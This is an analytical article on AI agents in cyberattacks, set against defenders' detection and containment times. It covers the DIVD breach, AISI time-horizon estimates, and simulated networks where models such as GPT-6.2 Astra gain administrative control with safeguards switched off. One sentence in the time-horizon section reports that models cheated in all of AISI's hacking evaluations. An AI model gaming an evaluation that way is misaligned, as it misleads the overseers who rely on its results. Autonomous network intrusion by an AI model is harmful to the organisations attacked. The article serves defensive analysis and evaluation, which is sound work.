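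Exposed servers do have an advantage over ordinary incident data, because an attacker's own lists and transcripts can include the organisations that the agent failed to enter. An incident response firm sees few failures, since it normally learns of an attack when a victim calls for help. With complete transcripts, CrowdStrike could publish how long the agent spent on every target, successful or not. That would remove a second selection problem, which is that companies choose which intervals to publish. An attacker with at least 15 victims produces many intervals, and one in which the agent recovers in 29 seconds is more interesting to read about than an afternoon without progress.

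### The rise in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin writes that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks, most prominently ARTEX. ARTEX was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026), written with Mandiant, also describes recent, highly automated intrusions that used such frameworks.

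This evidence is useful because it does not depend on attackers leaving a server open. However, it is biased toward noisy attacks, since those are the ones victims notice and report. The NCSC also did not quantify the rise.

CrowdStrike does give numbers. Its threat hunters had already reached their threefold increase in intrusions by agents by 21 October, when the second half of 2026 was only about 60% over, so the daily rate had risen nearly fivefold. Meyers said in September that the company had tracked 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. (He was speaking to Nicole's outlet, a paid media partner of CrowdStrike's conference.)

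Part of the increase could come from analysts getting better at recognizing agents. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents in the campaigns they tracked for Unit 42 used standard tools but left distinctive traces. As analysts learn to recognize those traces, they will identify agents in intrusions they would once have attributed to a person with a script. This seems unlikely to explain a fivefold increase within months, especially when the NCSC and Google report the same trend, but nobody has published the data to check.

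The number of attacks can also rise without each one taking less time. The NCSC attributes the growth in speed, scale and persistence largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap models, which make an attack less expensive to attempt. Suppose a security team faces ten intrusions a year and stops half of them in time, so five cause harm. If cheap agents raise the number of intrusions to 30, 15 cause harm, even if the intruders are no faster. In practice the number would probably be higher, because a team dealing with three intrusions at once takes longer to detect and contain each one.

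The attacks all targeted familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Much of that practice works by keeping intruders out, and an organisation that does so doesn't need to respond faster than the agent can act.

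## The breach of a Dutch security institute, and where defenders lose time

On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) through two flaws in its help-desk software that nobody had yet reported. DIVD is a volunteer organisation that looks for weaknesses in software and warns the people affected. Unlike most victims, it published how long its response took: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it.

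DIVD and the Dutch security company Merlon published a full reconstruction on 25 November. According to the summary in WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX, the framework behind many of that autumn's attacks. An agent took over an administrator's session 1.3 seconds after the administrator logged in. The attacker was inside for about 26 hours, and the agent wrote 990 small scripts in that time. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most.

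The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 help-desk tickets, nearly 49,000 email addresses and 34 phone numbers. DIVD says the attacker had partial access to old emails about vulnerabilities and to lists of vulnerable systems, but did not steal information about unpublished software flaws.

Merlon's chief executive, Earth Grob, said that any motivated amateur could now carry out such an attack. Whether an amateur could have carried out this one depends on who found the two flaws. An attacker who already knew about them was probably not an amateur, but an agent that found them unaided would have supplied much of the skill. Press accounts also differ on when the agent took over the attack. Columbus writes that agents ran it once the attackers had full control of the server, while Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, writes that an agent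 gained that control.

### DIVD's times against published attack times

A defender prevents harm if detection and containment together take less time than the attacker needs (D + C < H). At DIVD, detection took 19 minutes and containment took 28 hours, so detection made up about 1% of the total. An instant alarm would have ended the incident 19 minutes sooner. The team's work took nine of the 28 hours. If the team had started as soon as the alarm went off and worked for just as long, it would have finished 19 hours sooner.

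The published times are not fully consistent, but the differences don't change which step took longest. WATTBA says the alarm went off after 15 minutes, while DIVD gives a mean of 19 minutes, which may cover several alarms. The total of more than 28 hours is also longer than the 26 hours the attacker was inside, perhaps because the team was still closing off access after the attacker had stopped.

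The table compares DIVD's response with attack times from other cases. In an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider, the intruder compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

| Attack | Time taken | Would DIVD have detected it sooner? | Would DIVD have contained it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
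| CrowdStrike's case of theft through an employee's account | Under 5 min | No | No |
| Whole attack on Amazon's decoy | 12 min 42 s | No | No |
| Three servers in Microsoft's case | 13 min | No | No |
| CrowdStrike's average criminal breakout, 2025 | 29 min | Yes | No |
| Unit 42's cutoff for the fastest quarter of data thefts, 2025 | 72 min | Yes | No |
| Unit 42's extortion case with AI agents | Under 10 h | Yes | No |
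| Unit 42's median data theft, 2025 | 2 days | Yes | Yes |

DIVD's detection was fast enough for most of these attacks, but its containment was fast enough only for the last.

Human thieves would also have had about 28 hours before DIVD shut them out, so the breach is weak evidence that the defence failed because the attacker used AI. The attacker would probably have got the same data if the widely reported 1.3-second step had taken 13 minutes.

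Faster detection would have made little difference. Suppose harm is equally likely to occur at any moment and takes 24 hours on average to occur. A team with DIVD's times would prevent it in about 31% of cases, and instant detection would raise that by less than half a percentage point. Cutting the 19-hour wait to one hour would raise the share to 65%. But if harm took only two hours on average, even the team with the one-hour wait would prevent it less than 1% of the time, because the rest of its work would still take nine hours.

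Some advice to defenders focuses on detection. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* reports that the technology chief of the security company Trellix wants teams to detect threats within 15 minutes. DIVD lost the data even though it met that target or missed it by at most four minutes.

DIVD had divided its network into sealed-off parts, which kept the attacker from getting deeper. This defence worked without anyone having to respond. Such barriers lengthen H for whatever lies behind them, which gives a slow team more time.

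### Skilled volunteers who were not on duty

DIVD had 172 volunteers at the end of 2025. Most work in cybersecurity as their day job, according to DIVD's *A watchful eye in the digital world*. They are more skilled than the staff of many organisations but not on call around the clock. The attack began on a Monday evening, so the 19 hours before the first response covered a night and much of a working day. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, dates its case from 22 September, the day after the break-in. Its members had to assemble in person, Columbus reports. A bank with a night shift would presumably have responded sooner.

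It is not clear how much of the 19 hours was spent waiting. WATTBA says DIVD took no action until that time had passed, but Columbus's account could mean the team was already working out a containment plan during it. The remedy is to have someone on call if nobody was looking at the alarm, but a plan written in advance would help more if people were debating what to switch off.

DIVD also detected its intruder faster than many organisations do. The median victim in Mandiant's 2025 investigations took two weeks to notice an intruder. For a victim that slow, detection is the limiting step, and faster containment would rarely prevent a theft. Containment becomes the limiting step once an organisation has alarms as good as DIVD's.

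### Containment in four minutes

ReliaQuest's containment times suggest that automation could remove most of this delay. *AI-driven cyber attacks now breach networks in minutes* (Williams, 2026) reports times of four minutes with AI and automation and "up to 16 hours on average" by hand. ReliaQuest sells a platform for this kind of automation, and the executive who presented the figures runs the platform's operations.

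If DIVD had contained the attack four minutes after its 19-minute detection, the whole response would have taken 23 minutes. That is faster than the average criminal breakout in 2025 but too slow for the fastest attacks in the table. It would not have prevented the fastest data theft ReliaQuest reported for 2025, which took six minutes. Detection would then account for more than four-fifths of the response time, so a faster alarm would be worth paying for.

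The gap between four minutes and 16 hours probably overstates how much time automation saves. Software is most likely to handle the simple incidents, such as one suspicious login, and leave the hard ones to people. Suppose a company's staff take one hour to contain each of 80 simple incidents and 16 hours to contain each of 20 hard ones. If software then contains each simple incident in four minutes, the company can truthfully report four minutes with automation and 16 hours without, but its average over all incidents has fallen only from 4 hours to about 3 hours 15 minutes.

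Even so, the purchase could be well worth it, because the share of incidents contained within half an hour would rise from none to 80%. That share matters more than the average when attackers are fast. To judge the benefit, an outsider would need ReliaQuest's times for similar incidents with and without automation, and its definition of "contained". The definition matters because locking one account in four minutes is a much smaller job than closing every way into a network, which took DIVD nine hours.

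### The Hugging Face investigation

AI can also help defenders find out faster what an intruder did. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved thousands of actions. Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse their logs, which reportedly cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from days to hours.

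*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews the incident and calls the details preliminary because they come from the organisations involved. The figure in days is presumably an estimate of how long people would have needed, as in Unit 42's extortion case, since there is little reason to reconstruct the same attack twice.

Faster reconstruction shortens containment only if the team is waiting for the results. If six of DIVD's nine hours of containment were spent working out which systems the attacker had reached, and AI cut that to one hour, the total time would fall from about 28 hours to 23, and 19 of those hours would still pass before the first response.

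Hugging Face's investigators also lost time when safety guardrails blocked commercial AI models from analysing the real attack commands and malicious code. The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Attackers may not face this delay, because they can choose a model with weaker restrictions. Defenders could arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

Siddik treats the difference in speed and scale between attackers and defenders as a class of vulnerability in itself. The review cites trends in computing power, in the share of hacking tasks that AI models complete, and in the length of software tasks they can manage, but none of these shows how fast defenders work. Siddik also warns that the measures of AI ability are "not a common scale". There is no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work, and the closest substitute is times for both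 sides of the same incident, such as those DIVD published. Merlon knows of hardly any other fully public investigation of an attack by AI agents.

### Why defenders cannot simply automate containment

On the day the attacker entered DIVD, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published an argument that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) explains Chismon's reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Automated tools do well when the measure of success is clear, as it is for an attack, which either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no clear point of success.

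Mistakes also do defenders more harm. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas defenders act on live systems that their organisation needs. A faulty update can cut off staff who work remotely, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He wrote that some board members would care little whether an intruder or a failed defensive measure had knocked out the company's IT, but only the defender would be there to face their anger.

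Chismon recommends starting automation with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC offers a framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The agency is also building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

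The best reply uses his own framework. Some containment actions are narrow, predictable and easy to reverse, such as ending one suspicious session or disconnecting one server for an hour. Their success is also fairly easy to measure, because the session is either closed or still open. Defenders still can't be certain whether the intruder has another way in.

Acting automatically on an alarm is worthwhile if p × L > (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, L is the loss that acting at once would prevent, and F is the cost of acting on a false alarm. If disconnecting a help-desk server overnight costs €500 and would prevent a €100,000 loss from a real intrusion, the software should act even if only one alarm in 200 is genuine. If the disconnection would stop a factory at a cost of €1 million, the software should act only if the alarm is more than 90% likely to be genuine.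 Chismon's caution therefore makes sense for the factory but much less for the help desk.

A human can still be accountable in both cases by approving the rule in advance. Neely (2026), in *Hours, not weeks (McKinsey & Company)*, summarises similar advice from the consulting firm McKinsey to authorise playbooks in advance and give one decision-maker the power to override normal procedures during a confirmed attack. In one of McKinsey's cases, a critical flaw stayed unpatched for 11 days because no team had the authority to override a freeze on changes, a delay that could have been shortened without AI.

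Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026) reports a survey in which 91% of security practitioners said they planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That could mean anything from sorting alarms to shutting down servers, and the article's title suggests that AI is trusted less for containment than for detection.

Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can set off false alarms until the company disables its own systems or turns the automation off. Limiting how many accounts or servers the software may disconnect without approval would reduce that risk, but people would still have to make the larger decisions and find and close every other way in.

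## The AI Security Institute's cyber time horizons

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks their hacking ability with the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Models can clearly do much harder tasks than before, but the horizon doesn't measure how fast they work. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes or three hours to finish a task that would take an expert two hours.

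### How AISI calculates a horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). AISI applies a similar method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the procedure:

1. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need to complete it.
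2. It runs the model on the tasks and stops any run that reaches 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve falls to 80%.

Because of the logarithm, going from a 5-minute task to a 10-minute one counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10.

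AISI fits a logistic curve, as METR does. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's version as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

AISI's worked example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test. AISI doesn't give β for this model. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would be 64 minutes and the model would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would be more than four hours. An 80% horizon therefore can't be compared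 directly with a 50% horizon from another study.

An attacker also can't tell from an 80% success rate how much a second attempt would help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

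The AISI tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. They cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full set has 96 tasks. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest typically need at least ten years' experience.

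### The trend, and two models above it

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon becomes 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. AISI didn't state in its May post which period the November estimate covers, so a different starting date may explain part of the change.

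AISI found that its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The jump was not limited to AISI's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen other hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

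### Lyptus Research's study

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, used METR's method on a different set of tasks and also found that progress had sped up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. Lyptus measured the 50% horizon, which doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The best models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

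The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the 2019 starting point as GPT-2, with a horizon of 30 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is about 8.6 doublings, or roughly one every ten months over seven years.

| Study | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
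| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI calculated the last row from METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview. The three organisations used different tasks, so their agreement on a doubling time of four to six months is good evidence that recent progress was fast. But they tested many of the same models and used the same method, so a flaw in the method could affect all the studies.

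The horizons themselves are less reliable than the doubling times. Peters (2025), whose project later grew into Lyptus, found in June that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and that horizons doubled about every five months. At that rate, the five doublings from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours would take about two years, but the two results were less than a year apart. Much of the increase must have come from changes in method. For example, Peters gave each model only one attempt at a task.

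Attackers may also use models well behind the best ones, as the four groups that CrowdStrike traced almost always did. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, did about as well on AISI's tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. Lyptus had estimated that such models lag by 5.7 months. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind would have a little over half the best model's time horizon.

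### More tokens, longer horizons

AISI published its latest estimate around the start of July 2026 in *More compute, more capability*. Its blog listed no newer post on time horizons by 26 October, although by then AISI was testing newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The July estimate depends heavily on the token limit. The most capable models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Similarly, when Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

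The token limit also affects the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI didn't convert this into a doubling time, but if the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at 50 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the tests that these results draw on. The tests gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Around 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

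McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at low budgets indicate what poorly funded attackers could do, and results at high budgets what well-funded ones could do. But a criminal hoping for a ransom could easily pay for even 50 million tokens. In one of AISI's longer tests, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 50 million would cost about $43 and 2.5 million about $2. AISI chose the lower limit to compare models over time, and says this limit understates what they can do.

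The 14-hour figure is less certain than the trend. The longest task in AISI's set in May took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure is an extrapolation beyond the tasks it tested. The 2-hour figure is surprisingly low, because with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Failures on shorter tasks or a different way of fitting the curve might explain this, but AISI doesn't give a reason.

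### Too few long tasks

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

The effect of errors in the human times depends on which tasks have them. If every task takes twice as long as AISI estimates, every horizon should be doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. If AISI has overestimated the times for only the long tasks, its horizons for the newest models are too long and progress looks faster than it was. METR (2026) raises this concern about its own tests, where most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

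A single horizon can also be imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, on mostly software tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also depend on how researchers combine the human times. METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts, and the arithmetic mean would make its estimates of task length about 25% higher. METR also leaves out people who gave up, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.

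AISI's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the time horizons of the best models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit, and always solved the sixth without the limit. AISI can only locate a model's 80% horizon if some tasks are long enough for the model to start failing. If a model solves nearly everything, including a 12-hour task, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. AISI said in May that success rates without the token limit were so high that it could not calculate horizons.

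Some successes may not be genuine, either. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Any cheating it missed would make the horizons too long.

### Task difficulty and elapsed time

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long they take the AI. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't report exact times because they vary with the company running the model and the software around it.

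The human time in a time horizon corresponds only roughly to T0, the time an attacker would need without AI, because it is an expert's time and the attacker may be an amateur. The horizon doesn't include T1, the time the attacker needs with AI, so it can't be used to calculate the time saved.

Suppose an intruder has just broken into a company, and an expert would need two more hours to steal its data. Models A and B both have an 80% horizon of two hours, and this job is typical of the tasks used to estimate that horizon. When they succeed, Model A takes 10 minutes and Model B takes 40. The company's security team needs 30 minutes to detect and contain an intruder.

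| Who does the work | 80% horizon | Time to theft | Time saved | Does the team prevent the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 2 h | – | Yes |
| Model A | 2 h | 10 min | 1 h 50 min | No, unless the model fails |
| Model B | 2 h | 40 min | 1 h 20 min | Yes |

Model A and Model B have the same time horizon and are both much faster than the expert, but Model A steals the data in 80% of intrusions and Model B never does.

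A longer horizon doesn't necessarily give defenders less time. Suppose a new version of Model B has an 80% horizon of eight hours but still needs 40 minutes for this job. If β is 1, its chance of completing the job rises from 80% to 94%. The 30-minute team still stops it every time. A team that needs an hour suffers more thefts, because the model fails less often, but has as much time to respond as before.

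The token limit further weakens the link between horizon and speed. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens every six minutes. A run that uses 2.5 million tokens takes 15 minutes, while one that uses 50 million takes five hours. The agent may therefore be slow to complete some of the hardest tasks it can do with the larger budget, which could give defenders time to notice it. But if the work can be split between ten agents that use five million tokens each, they could finish in half an hour.

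Without timings of the agents' runs, it isn't clear whether agents keep their speed advantage on longer tasks. AISI says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. On those round numbers, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs roughly 1,000 times as many tokens, so an agent that processes tokens at a constant rate would lose much of its lead. But AISI also says that the tokens needed rise roughly in proportion to human time, and in that case the agent would keep its lead.

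When agents fail during a task also matters to defenders, because an agent that usually gets stuck near the end does more in the network than one that gets stuck at the start. Zhao shows that a horizon curve often can't reveal this, because the same curve can fit agents whose risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as they work. Repeated runs of the same tasks give some evidence, but only under strong assumptions.

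Even exact timings for AISI's tasks would reveal little about the detection window, because attackers can do much of this work, such as reverse engineering a program, on their own machines before they break in. AISI separately tests the work that follows a break-in, using simulated company networks. It leaves those results out of its time horizons because it had only two such networks in May.

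## The AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

An intruder usually needs dozens of steps to take over a company's network, each depending on earlier ones. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. In April 2026, the best model completed one of AISI's easier ranges in fewer than half of its attempts. By November, two models could complete the hardest range every time. AISI has also published how long some of these attacks took, but nobody was defending the networks.

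### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI planted an attack route for the models to find. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed it and averaged 16 steps.

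Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. In a real company, an agent that stopped at that point might already have reached data worth stealing, so the completion rate could understate how often it would do harm.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3. With so few attempts, these differences could be luck. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their results would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. Small improvements on each step can also greatly change how often a model completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at 96% of them would complete the whole attack about 27% of the time, and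 one that succeeded at 98% would complete it about 52% of the time.

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to complete the range, but AISI warned against concluding that this version was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

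Such attacks soon spread beyond the leading American companies' models. *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August 2026, states that models outside a small closed group could by then attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish. That was about four months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. AISI had found roughly the same lag between closed and downloadable models on its shorter hacking tasks.

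### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not plant a route this time, so the models had to find their own. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

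| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
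| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 h | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 h | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it would always succeed, but a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20.

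Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The range ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

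A setup error also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started with the network already compromised. This matters a lot for judging whether the models could have got in from outside, but less for judging their post-compromise work, because an intruder at that stage already has a foothold. Even so, the error may have given the models a better foothold than a real intruder would have had.

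Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which could have made the attack harder by leaving fewer ways in, or easier by leaving less to navigate. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

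### Abilities that earlier models lacked

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never completed Zero Energy, while the two Astra models always did. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the difference is too large to be luck, and it shows that the best models have become more capable.

The Astra models also succeeded in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI says they carried out "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The agencies and companies that say AI has given attackers no new methods are describing real attacks, mostly carried out with older models, so their statements may soon be out of date.

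A model like this would give a criminal who could never have done such research a new ability, rather than save them time. A team of experts might have found the same techniques unaided, but it is unclear whether that would have taken days or months, because the figures that the press took from AISI's technical report include no human time for Zero Energy.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 finished runs. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", though the setup error may also have helped the model. Either way, success on Zero Energy is not enough to show that a model can defeat any well-defended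 network.

Criminals also can't simply use the model that AISI tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The company rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI says its results support that rating. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

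### Five hours or fifteen

The comparison between the two Astra models is more informative about speed because both always succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 15.4 hours, 64% less. A time horizon, which depends only on whether a model succeeds, would not distinguish them on this range.

Median cost fell by almost as much, from $429 to $168. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Part of the time saving could come from faster computers or a lighter load on OpenAI's servers.

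The most widely reported time, 5 hours 18 minutes, was from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) used that time in its headline and gave the median, which was almost three times as long, further down.

Unlike CrowdStrike's fastest breakout of the year, the fastest run may matter in practice, because an attacker can start many runs at once and needs only one to succeed. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with these times add up to more than four days, so AISI must have done some of them at the same time. An attacker who started all 12 together and stopped when the first succeeded would have waited 5 hours 18 minutes and paid about $600. But on a real network, 12 agents would set off more alarms than one and might get in one another's way.

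These times can be compared with defenders' response times if the start of a run counts as initial access and control of the research systems counts as the harm. DIVD, the Dutch institute, took about 28 hours to detect and contain its intruder. A team that slow would have failed to stop GPT-6.2 Astra in at least half of its runs, but would have stopped GPT-6 Astra in at least half. A team that took five hours would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra in every run.

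That comparison may overstate defenders' chances, because a real thief might find valuable data long before gaining administrative control, and AISI did not ask the models to work quickly.

The target can make an even bigger difference than the model. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents in a test by the consultancy Booz Allen needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial control systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was almost 60 times as long. The gap suggests that no single figure can describe how fast AI agents are, and that good defences can be worth having even if an agent eventually gets past them, because they may delay it by many hours. However, the two tests had different goals, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder Zero Energy was.

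### Human hours and model hours

AISI's posts from April and May show models' progress on The Last Ones by the number of tokens used. They don't give elapsed times for that range, so the time saved can't be calculated from them by subtracting a model's time from the 20 human hours. Zero Energy's 15.4 hours can't fill the gap because it is a different network.

Thesis9 notes that some outlets made a worse comparison, describing the model as doing in five hours what had taken people five months. AISI spent those five months building the range, so the figure does not show how long people would need to attack it.

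Even with a model's time for The Last Ones, the comparison would be weak, because the 20 hours are an estimate rather than a human team's measured time. If AISI's experts estimated only how long the 32 steps take to carry out, they left out the hours a real intruder would waste on dead ends. A person working office hours would also need two and a half days to do 20 hours of work, while a model can work through the night. A model that took 20 hours would therefore save no labour time by this measure, but it would finish more than a day earlier.

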